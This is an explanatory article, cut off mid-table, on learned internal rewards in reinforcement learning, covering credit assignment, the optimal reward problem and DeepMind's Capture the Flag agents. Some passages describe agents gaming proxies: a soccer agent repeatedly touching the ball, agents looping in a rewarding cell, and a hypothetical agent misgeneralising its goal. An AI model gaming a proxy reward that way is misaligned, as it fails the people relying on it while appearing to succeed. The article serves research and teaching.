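# Learned internal rewards as stand-ins for winning, and their risks in multi-agent training

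## Why is a win or a loss too little to learn from?

A learned internal reward is a running score that a game-playing program receives during training in place of the match result. A second process uses match results to adjust the score so that training on it produces wins. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It addresses a problem in any long game, where a win or a loss alone gives the program too little to learn from.

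In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set up matches of Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two played for five minutes, and the team that carried more of the other side's flags back to its own base won. Each program-controlled player acted 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a match. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), a program that had only the match outcome to learn from, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, learned nothing. The same program, trained in the same way, did learn once it received points for events during play, such as picking up a flag. The match outcome was a fine measure of success, but it came too seldom and too late to show which of the 4,500 actions had mattered.

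### Reward, return and credit

Reinforcement learning calls the program in training the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (here, the positions of the players and flags, of which the agent sees only its own first-person view). The agent picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

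return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, with a short row of cells that has a single reward at one end. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the next reward, so only the cell beside the goal has a defined best move. With γ = 1, every move is worth the same, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually and loses nothing by taking longer. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is best.

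A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step and dense if it arrives often. A match outcome is about as sparse as a reward can be, and it leaves the agent with the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines it as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey illustrates it with a tiny game in which the first move alone decides everything, so the later moves in a winning run precede the win without contributing to it.

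The simplest training methods make an action more likely if a good result followed it and less likely if a bad one did. Applied to a whole match, this produces two errors that *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes: training reinforces useless actions that happened to occur in successes, and suppresses useful ones that happened to occur in failures. These errors average out over enough matches, since a useless action occurs in losses about as often as in wins, but this can take a very large number of matches. If one action in one kind of situation raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, and outcomes are scored as 1 and −1, the agent would need roughly 20,000 matches with the action and another 20,000 without it before the difference in average outcome reached two standard errors. DeepMind's full training took about 450,000 matches, in which an agent took two billion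 actions, each chosen from 540 options.

The problem is probably even worse early in training. Two teams that move at random will seldom complete a capture, so many of their matches presumably end in a draw with a reward of 0, which gives the agent nothing to reinforce.

The same problem arises outside video games. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes agents that browse or program for 10 to more than 100 turns and then receive one reward for success or failure. A wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

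### What the discount does to a distant result

DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents with a discount of 0.99 per step. That looks close to 1, but it compounds. A reward n steps ahead carries a weight of 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps ahead | Playing time | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 7 seconds | 0.37 |
| 900 | 1 minute | 0.0001 |
| 4,500 | 5 minutes | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Discounted to the start of the match, the difference between winning and losing is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of a point, which is effectively zero. Only actions in the closing seconds are near enough to the outcome for it to noticeably affect their value, and by then the match may well be decided.

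A discount nearer to 1 would give the outcome more weight in early steps, but it would also add noise. At 0.9998, the outcome would keep a weight of about 0.4 even from the first step. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats the discount as a way to reduce noise. In effect, the discount drops any consequence that arrives much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 5,000 at 0.9998. With the longer window, the return that follows an action also contains the effects of thousands of other actions by the agent, its teammate and both opponents. This makes the estimate of what any one action contributed noisier, so the agent needs more play to average out the noise.

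A low discount introduces bias, a systematic error, because it ignores late consequences. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. Both options are therefore bad in a long game, since a discount of 0.99 nearly eliminates the influence of the match outcome, while one of 0.9998 restores it along with the noise of the entire match.

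A dense reward avoids the long wait for a win or loss. If a useful result earns a reward within a few seconds of the action that caused it, a discount factor of 0.99 is adequate. Success then depends on whether the agent is rewarded for the right results.

### Why a value function does not solve the problem

Agents already have a dense, learned signal in the value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. The value function supplies a number at every step and helps with credit assignment.

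Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works a small example. A corridor has three cells: left, middle and right. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the matter, nothing else pays anything, and γ is 0.9. The value of the middle cell, V, must satisfy

V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V,

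which gives V ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives the left-hand cell a value of 0.857. Moving from left to middle therefore earns a reward of 0, yet the value rises from 0.857 to 0.976, and an agent that has learned these values can recognise the step as progress before any reward arrives.

The corridor works because the agent reaches the reward often enough to learn from it. A value function only predicts the reward that the agent is given. If the agent has never met a nonzero reward, the prediction is zero everywhere. And in Capture the Flag at a discount of 0.99, even a perfect prediction of the discounted match outcome would stay flat at practically zero until the last seconds. A learned internal reward changes the quantity under prediction. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, put the division of labour this way: a reward holds knowledge about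 "what" the agent should strive to do, while a policy holds knowledge about "how" to behave. Their system learns a reward and, separately, a value function. (The two can meet in potential-based shaping, which pays the agent for changes in a score assigned to states.)

### Curiosity is something else

Many papers call a learned internal reward an "intrinsic reward", a term that also covers curiosity bonuses, which have a different purpose. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for visiting rarely seen states or for meeting observations it failed to predict. Researchers mostly design these bonuses by hand, without a particular task in mind, hoping that an agent that explores widely will come across whatever a given task rewards.

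A bonus for rare observations may also draw an agent to noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The other runs a display of random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. The paper proves that, over 64 steps or more, agents get the highest total from a standard bonus for rare observations if they skip the answer and watch the display. Two rewards based on how predictable an observation is lead to the same choice.

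Training with a learned stand-in for winning has two loops. The inner loop trains the policy on the internal reward, and the outer loop changes the internal reward according to match outcomes. An internal reward for staring at a display should lead to lost matches and be dropped, whereas a fixed curiosity bonus stays the same whatever the match outcomes. The two kinds of reward can still encourage similar behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward learned purely to raise the agent's score on its tasks came to encourage exploration of uncertain places, because exploring raised the score in some of those tasks.

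### When the environment contains other learners

So far the environment has been fixed. In a game with several learners, the next state depends on every player's actions, and each player has its own reward. If all the other players keep their policies fixed, they are in effect part of the environment, and the remaining player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A policy that solves this problem is a best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its policy alone.

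How good an equilibrium is depends on how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner whose policy cannot randomise will cycle through the four combinations for as long as training lasts, and that a flat learning curve in such a run is not evidence that learning has settled.

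General-sum games don't have this restriction. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Garrido-Merchán's numbers, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is each player's best response whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

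Capture the Flag is zero-sum between the teams when only the match outcome counts, but not necessarily when points count. Quake's default scheme gives 6 points to the player who captures a flag and takes none from the team that conceded it. Agents trained on these points are therefore playing a somewhat different game from one in which only the match outcome counts.

The easiest way to find opponents is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. This guarantees an evenly matched opponent, which is useful because an agent learns little from a match that one side is certain to win. But the agent wins about half of its decisive matches however good it becomes, so you can't tell from its win rate in training whether it is improving.

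### Four levels and the gaps between them

With learned rewards, what an agent "is trained to do" can mean at least four things.

| Level | Meaning | In Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designers want from the agent | Skilled play on unfamiliar maps with unfamiliar teammates |
| Match outcome | The win, draw or loss at the end | More captures than the other team after five minutes |
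| Internal reward | The learned score that training maximises | Points for events such as picking up a flag |
| The agent's own goal | What the trained policy steers towards, in new situations as well as old ones | An open question until somebody tests it |

"Goal" in the last row describes behaviour and doesn't imply wishes or awareness. Each level can differ from the one above it.

An agent can win its training matches without being what the designers wanted. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted policies that would hold up across different maps, team sizes and teammates. They asked two professional games testers to play against a pair of trained agents on one complicated map. After six hours of practice, the testers were winning consistently because they had worked out which routes the agents preferred and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. On maps that changed with every match, the same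 testers won only 25% of the time. Beating other agents on ever-changing maps had evidently not rid the agents of predictable habits. This is an imperfect example of the problem, because match outcomes did expose the weakness once the agents faced the right opponents. No number of extra matches would help a designer who also wants something the score doesn't record, such as fair play.

The internal reward can diverge from the match outcome. Murphy's example is a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, step away and touch it again repeatedly, without ever trying to win. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which an agent scores higher on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, while doing worse at the goal itself.

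Finally, an agent trained on a sound internal reward can still learn a different goal. Training on a reward adjusts a network's weights, and more than one goal may fit everything that happened in training. On DeepMind's indoor maps, the red team's flag belonged in a red room and the blue team's in a blue one. A blue agent could be rewarded correctly for captures but learn to head for the red room. In training, it would fetch flags, collect its reward and win. If the red team's flag were then moved to a grey room, the agent would cross the map as skilfully as before, but to an empty red room. This agent is hypothetical, but it illustrates a known pattern called goal misgeneralisation. On the original maps, neither its rewards nor its wins would have distinguished it from an agent that was pursuing the flag.

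## Why can an invented reward teach better than the true one?

A chess program may learn faster if it is rewarded for capturing the opposing queen as well as for winning, even though its designer cares about the queen only as a means to a win. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses this example to separate two purposes that a single reward usually serves, evaluating the agent and teaching it. The teaching reward can then be anything, and the best one is whichever produces the agent that scores highest on the evaluation reward.

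### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this question a precise form. A fitness function, named after fitness in biology, scores an agent's whole lifetime. The agent itself learns from a reward function, which may be quite different. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

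r_best = argmax (over r in R) of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning method and settings. A(r) is the same agent learning from the reward function r.
- R is the set of reward functions under consideration.
- M is an environment, drawn at random from a distribution P.
- h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observes and does in M while it learns from r.
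- F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. For a game-playing agent, it could be the number of matches won.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime, and argmax means the r for which this average is highest.

The formula scores a reward r by how well this particular agent does over its whole lifetime when it starts from scratch and learns from r. Early mistakes count, so r scores well only if the agent learns from it fast enough. The agent's lifetime is the inner loop, and the search over r is the outer loop.

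If R contains a reward equal to fitness, the best reward in R must do at least as well as that one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

The first experiment of 2009 used a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water. Their locations were fixed during each lifetime of 75,000 steps but varied between lifetimes. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Eating prevented hunger for one step, but only worked if the agent was not thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the agent had to drink to keep eating.

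The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers defined a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of numbers between −1 and 1, and judged each at the best learning and exploration rates they found for it. This set won:

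| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on fitness alone takes only two values, one for hungry and one for not hungry. Many other rewards outperformed the best reward of this kind, and all of them penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the gap between −0.05 and −0.01 in the table. With larger penalties, the agent was thirsty less often but ate too rarely.

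A small penalty on every step that the agent is thirsty helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback when it drinks and the penalty stops. Without the penalty, the agent would have to walk to the water, drink, walk to the food and eat before it received any sign that drinking was useful.

The negative rewards also help the agent explore. Its estimates start near zero, so any action that leaves it hungry turns out worse than estimated, and actions it has not tried look better by comparison. A reward of zero for being hungry does not have this effect. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why the simplest fitness-based rewards, which are positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly.

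The winning reward was only the best of the 3,240 candidates. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used an evolutionary search that was not limited to a fixed list of values and found a better reward for the same task, using the same two facts about hunger and thirst.

The second experiment of 2009 replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box held food, which the agent could eat only in the step right after opening the box. The box then stayed open and empty, with a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did in the first 10,000 steps could raise its fitness.

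Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards. In the version of their experiment where food appeared only after 10,000 steps, the best reward they found gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but −0.01 if a box had just opened. This made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty, so agents with this reward practised before the food appeared and then ate at close to full speed straight away. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started to learn what boxes were for only when the food arrived.

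The largest gap came from an experiment that Singh and colleagues added in 2010. The agent moved around a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. It could see the worm only from the same cell. Once it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent planned its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model used only the agent's current observation, so it had no record of which corridors the agent had just checked.

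The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for an action repeated after one step and 0.99 for one repeated after 100 steps. The best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus at 0.989.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
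| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

The agent with the true reward did far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before, so the agent got stuck. The invented bonus kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor, roughly as an agent with a memory would have done.

### The argument from the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that substitute rewards work by making up for the agent's limits. An agent that has no limits and whose reward is exactly what the designer wants already does as well as any agent could, so no substitute can improve on that. They offered this as a conjecture, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, list it among the known results. The agent in the box experiment was short of time, and the one in the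 worm experiment was short of memory.

A small example shows what happens when an agent has too little foresight. Suppose five cells are in a row, with a small prize at one end and a large prize at the other. The agent can move left or right, or stay put. Fitness is the value of the prize it takes, and taking either prize ends the game. On each move, the agent receives the reward of the cell it ends up in.

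| | Small prize | Start | Cell A | Cell B | Large prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Substitute | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

An agent that looks only one move ahead does badly with the true reward. From the start it sees a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so it takes the small prize. With the substitute reward, it moves to A for a reward of 2, then to B for 3, and then takes the large prize, which raises its fitness from 1 to 10.

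Now suppose an agent looks ahead without limit, with a discount factor of 0.9. With the true reward, the large prize is three moves away and worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at the start, so the agent collects it. With the substitute, the agent reaches B and can either take 10 or stay for 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. It stays in B forever, and its fitness falls from 10 to 0.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) reports a similar result. In a gridworld with three rooms, the optimal value function itself served as the reward, so cells closer to the goal generally gave more reward. This did no better than a random set of negative rewards. The agents spent much of their time in a single spot short of the goal, apparently because they had found a loop that kept giving them reward.

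To measure the effect of foresight, Sorg and colleagues repeated the worm experiment with a worm that the agent could see from anywhere. They let the agent plan between 0 and 9 moves ahead and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9, the true reward was optimal because the agent could plan a route to the worm from any cell. At the depths in between, the substitute reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning at least two moves further ahead.

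With the best substitute reward, the forgetful agent, for which the worm is hidden, ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that keeps track of the corridors it has checked. So the reward made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

These comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the reward. Testing each of the 3,240 rewards in the first experiment for a single 75,000-step lifetime takes 243 million steps. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward merely exists, and strong mitigation when the agent does better even after using part of its own computing time to search for one. They demonstrated strong mitigation in some small test environments and in the board game Othello.

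### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

The search is easier to justify if many agents can use the result. Zheng and colleagues replaced exhaustive search with a gradient method and represented the reward as a neural network with a memory, which takes the agent's entire history as input. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and lasts many episodes. The outer loop adjusts the reward to maximise the lifetime return, the discounted sum of the task's own rewards over all those episodes. A reward that makes the agent explore can therefore score well even if the exploratory episode goes badly, as long as later episodes benefit enough.

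| Task | Set-up | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal, in a new place each lifetime | Visiting new cells until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects with new values each lifetime: B never pays, C never costs, A can do either | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then repeating the better of A and C |
| Key-Box | As above, but the objects are boxes and the agent needs a key that pays nothing | Fetching the key first |
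| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the better object shortly before the swap |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, while standard curiosity bonuses kept distracting it. In Key-Box, which has more than three billion states, agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. In the last task, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's favourite object a few episodes before the objects swapped values. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted quickly to the change.

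Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward from Random ABC to agents it had not been tuned for. Some had their controls reversed, so that "left" moved them right. Others had four extra diagonal moves. A third group used Q-learning, although the reward came from training a different kind of learner. The reward helped all of them because it depends on changes in the agent's situation, not on particular actions. Policies did not transfer as well. RL², a method that passes on a trained policy, beat the learned reward when nothing changed but did poorly when the controls were reversed.

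### When the learner or the environment changes

Bratman and colleagues point out that the best reward depends on the agent A, the environments P and the fitness F, which all appear in the formula. So a reward that suits one learner may be wrong for a stronger one, as in the row of five cells, or for the same learner in different environments.

The most direct evidence comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They reused the hungry and thirsty agent, with episodes of 200 steps, and ranked 5,196 rewards by how much the agent ate during training. They then ranked the rewards again after changing the agent's discount or learning rate. If the same rewards were good for every learner, the correlation between rankings would be close to 1. It was 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

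Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each reward had only ten runs. But Booth and colleagues tested one striking case 1,000 more times. The reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. It taught a short-sighted learner much better than a far-sighted one. Average total fitness was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount of 0.99.

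Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four standard algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The true reward was the best of the 107 for two of the four algorithms.

Some rewards also failed when the environment changed. Of 30 experts who each designed a reward for this task, 25 submitted one that still made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 submitted one that did so for opposite corners. One expert gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy was to stay in that state and collect the 0.5, much as the far-sighted agent stays in cell B. But the experts wrote these rewards by hand in an hour, and an outer loop that tested each reward with the food in every position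 would have penalised this one.

Other rewards transferred well between environments. Sorg and colleagues built two more environments, each with a spot that the agent's model could not represent correctly. One had a dark room where the agent could not tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both, the best reward penalised the agent for going where its predictions had recently been wrong.

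| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 14 | 34 |
| Reward tuned for the dark room | 90 | 78 |
| Reward tuned for the fan | 90 | 81 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other environment because the agent had the same weakness in both. This kind of penalty might even suit a stronger learner, since it would shrink as the agent's predictions improved. A fixed reward for a particular event would not shrink in this way.

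How the outer loop tests a reward also matters. Researchers usually judge a reward learned from human preferences by the policy trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of these rewards failed when used to train a new policy from scratch. Zheng and colleagues' method makes this failure less likely, because every lifetime starts with a fresh policy.

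The experiments support the claim that a reward can suit one learner and fail another, but they are weaker evidence about much stronger learners. Sorg and colleagues tuned a separate reward for each planning depth and did not report giving a shallow planner's reward to a deep one. Zheng and colleagues tested their reward on a different kind of learner, but not necessarily a more capable one. Nearly all of this work used small grids with a single agent, where the researchers could measure fitness exactly.

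In a long training run, the learner also changes. A reward for picking up the flag may help a beginner but distract an expert who would do better to defend. A reward with fixed numbers stays the same for both. A reward can change as the agent improves if it depends on the agent's history, or if the outer loop keeps adjusting its numbers during training.

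## How did the Capture the Flag agents learn their own rewards?

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, called For The Win (FTW), trained on rewards that changed as the agents improved. Each agent had its own table of 13 reward values, one for each kind of event in the game, and an outer loop changed the values according to which agents were winning. Jaderberg and colleagues described the method in a 2018 preprint, and *Science* published the work in May 2019.

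### The rules and the 13 events

To capture a flag, a player runs to the other team's base, picks up the flag by touching it, carries it home and touches its own team's flag. A team can score only while its own flag is at its base, so it has to recover a missing flag first. Players can also tag opponents with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The dropped flag returns to its base at once if a player from its own team touches it, but an attacker can continue the attack by touching it first.

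Quake awards points for some of these events. In the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues list 13 events and give each a sign, positive for good events and negative for bad ones:

| Event | Sign | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures a flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures a flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
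| The agent picks up a flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up a flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, who has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, who has no flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture a flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up a flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

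Quake's scheme has no penalties, but an FTW agent had a nonzero weight for all 13 events from the start. Its first table followed the formula

weight = ε × sign,

with ε drawn at random between 0.1 and 10, in such a way that a value below 1 was as likely as one above it. The formula contains a single ε, which suggests that all 13 weights in an agent's first table had the same size. If so, a capture was initially worth no more than a pick-up.

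The designers chose which events counted and whether each was good or bad, and the agents learned only how large each reward or penalty should be. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, says that the agents learn "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". This is accurate for the outer loop, which used only match outcomes. But from the first match, the inner loop had a signal for every pick-up, tag and capture, with the sign the designers considered right.

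At each step, an agent received an 84 by 84 pixel image, its previous action and its previous reward. It did not see the event list directly. Because the previous reward was an input, the reward table affected what the agent perceived as well as what it trained on.

### Two objectives

In slightly simpler notation than the preprint's, the two loops maximise

J_inner(π) = E[w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + …]

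J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins), where π is the policy that results from training on J_inner with w and φ

- π is the agent's policy.
- eₜ is whatever happened at step t, and w(eₜ) is its weight in the agent's table, or 0 if none of the 13 events occurred.
- γ is the discount, 0.99.
- φ stands for the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network.
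- E is the average, and P the probability, over maps, teammates and opponents. A draw counts as a coin toss.

This is a version of the optimal reward problem, with winning as the fitness and tables of 13 signed weights as the candidate rewards. Singh and colleagues started a new learner for every candidate, but the FTW agents kept what they had learned when their tables changed partway through training. A table could therefore do well because it suited the agents at that stage, even if a new learner could have learned nothing from it.

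Multiplying all 13 weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy for J_inner unchanged. Only the ratios between weights, such as how many pick-ups a capture is worth, affect which policy is best. The overall scale can still affect training, because the agents' full training objective included other terms, such as a bonus for varied actions.

### Thirty agents and their opponents

DeepMind trained 30 agents at once, each with its own network, reward table and settings. It ran 1,920 matches in parallel and drew the players for each match from these agents. Each agent played 450,000 matches, or roughly four years of continuous play.

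To compare the agents, Jaderberg and colleagues adapted the Elo rating system from chess. They treated a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, which gives

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is blue's total rating minus red's. Since teammates changed from match to match, the ratings could separate an agent's contribution from its partners'.

Each match began with one agent drawn at random. The other three places went preferentially to agents of similar skill. The preprint's formula is a bell curve centred on a 50% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of one sixth:

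| First agent's chance of beating the candidate | Relative odds of picking the candidate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 33% or 67% | 0.61 |
| 17% or 83% | 0.14 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.01 |

An evenly matched agent was thus about 90 times as likely to be picked for a match as one certain to win or lose. The four agents then joined the two teams at random. This matchmaking kept most matches uncertain enough to learn from and gave each agent varied teammates and opponents.

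### Copying and mutation

The outer loop used population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. The method trains many networks in parallel and occasionally replaces a weak one with an altered copy of a stronger one. It only requires comparing how well the agents are doing, so there is no need to calculate how a small change in a reward weight would affect the chance of winning.

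The 2017 paper uses a toy example to show why this can work with imperfect proxies. Two workers each start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.9. Their true score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), but they can't train on it directly. One trains on 1.2 − x² and the other on 1.2 − y². Without copying, each reduces one number to 0 and leaves the other at 0.9, so both end with a true score of about 0.4. If the worker with the lower true score regularly copies the other's position and slightly changes its own direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from copying positions, because a worker that is reducing y can start from a position where x is already small.

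The true score is exact in the toy example, but in Capture the Flag it was a win probability estimated from match results. For each agent, the procedure periodically drew a second agent and used their ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. According to the preprint, if the first agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%", "the losing agent" copied the better one.

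That threshold is odd if taken literally. Two equally good agents each win 50% of the time, so the rule would call for a copy even though neither is better. An agent with a 65% chance of winning would also meet the condition, even though it is the likely winner. The intended rule may have been that an agent copied an opponent that would beat it at least 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 74 rating points. The literal rule would trigger far more copying, and frequent copying makes the agents in a population more alike.

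Suppose agent A is rated 1,000 and agent B is rated 1,100. A team of two As totals 2,000 against 2,200 for two Bs, so it wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 24%. On either reading of the rule, A replaces its own network, all 13 reward weights and its training settings with B's.

The procedure then mutated the inherited value with a probability of 5%, raising or lowering it by 20%. If B's weight for a pick-up was 1.0, A would most likely keep 1.0, but it might get 0.8 or 1.2.

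Jaderberg and colleagues don't spell out whether the 5% applies to each weight separately. In the 2017 version of the method, each setting changed independently, so this is the more natural reading. It gives the following odds for the 13 weights:

| Reward weights changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One | 35% |
| Two or more | 14% |

About half of all mutations would then leave the reward table unchanged, though the copy could still differ from the original in its learning rate or some other setting. If the 5% applied to the table as a whole, 95% of mutations would leave it unchanged.

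Mutation multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could never change the weight's sign. It could shrink a weight towards zero, but shrinking it to a tenth of its size took 11 reductions in a row. The fixed signs matter if the designers got a sign wrong, or if the right sign depends on the situation. For example, when an opponent tags an agent that has no flag, the agent reappears at its own base, which may be where a defender is needed. An FTW agent's penalty for being tagged could shrink, but it could not become a reward. The agents also could not learn a reward for an event that was missing from the list, such as blocking a corridor.

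After a mutation, the agent played at least 1,000 matches before it could copy and mutate again. The inner loop was much faster, updating the network every 3,200 steps of play, so the agent had about 1,400 updates to adapt to its new reward. If it then won more often, its rating rose and weaker agents copied it.

### How the weights moved

Jaderberg and colleagues charted three of the 13 weights over the 450,000 matches. The weight for picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both roughly doubled. These changes make sense if beginners gain most from fetching the flag and experts gain most from stopping the other team.

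The agents' behaviour changed as well. To measure this, the researchers cut recorded matches into two-second stretches and described each with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent could see its teammate. A program sorted the stretches into 32 clusters of similar play. Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a teammate was very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. The agents defended their home base more towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures rose.

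Either the higher penalty or the improving opponents could have caused the defending, since better attackers make defence more useful under almost any reward. A training run with the penalty held constant would help to separate these explanations, but Jaderberg and colleagues don't report one.

The weights could also be the result of chance. If a line of agents mutated every 1,000 matches throughout training, each weight would change about 22 times. With no selection, and with rises and falls equally likely, a weight would end up at least twice its original size about one time in eight. Such a chance change can spread through a whole population because agents copy one another. An agent copies a network and its reward table together, so a strong network can spread a table that did not help make it strong.

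The Capture the Flag curves come from one population, so repeating the run would be a good check, because weights that matter should move the same way each time. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied this test to DeepMind agents that played simulated football. They ran one experiment three times, and two of the training settings followed similar paths in all three runs.

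The football agents provide some independent support for the general pattern. They had rewards for scoring, conceding, moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The weight for moving towards the ball soon fell in relative importance, much like the weight for picking up the flag. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero at first, then grew towards the end of training. So in both games, the agents put more weight on defence once they could attack.

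### Which part made the difference?

FTW had several new parts, so its success doesn't by itself show that the learned reward helped. The preprint compares five versions:

| Version | Plays with | Reward | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Copies of itself | Match outcome | One speed |
| Self-play with points | Copies of itself | Quake's points | One speed |
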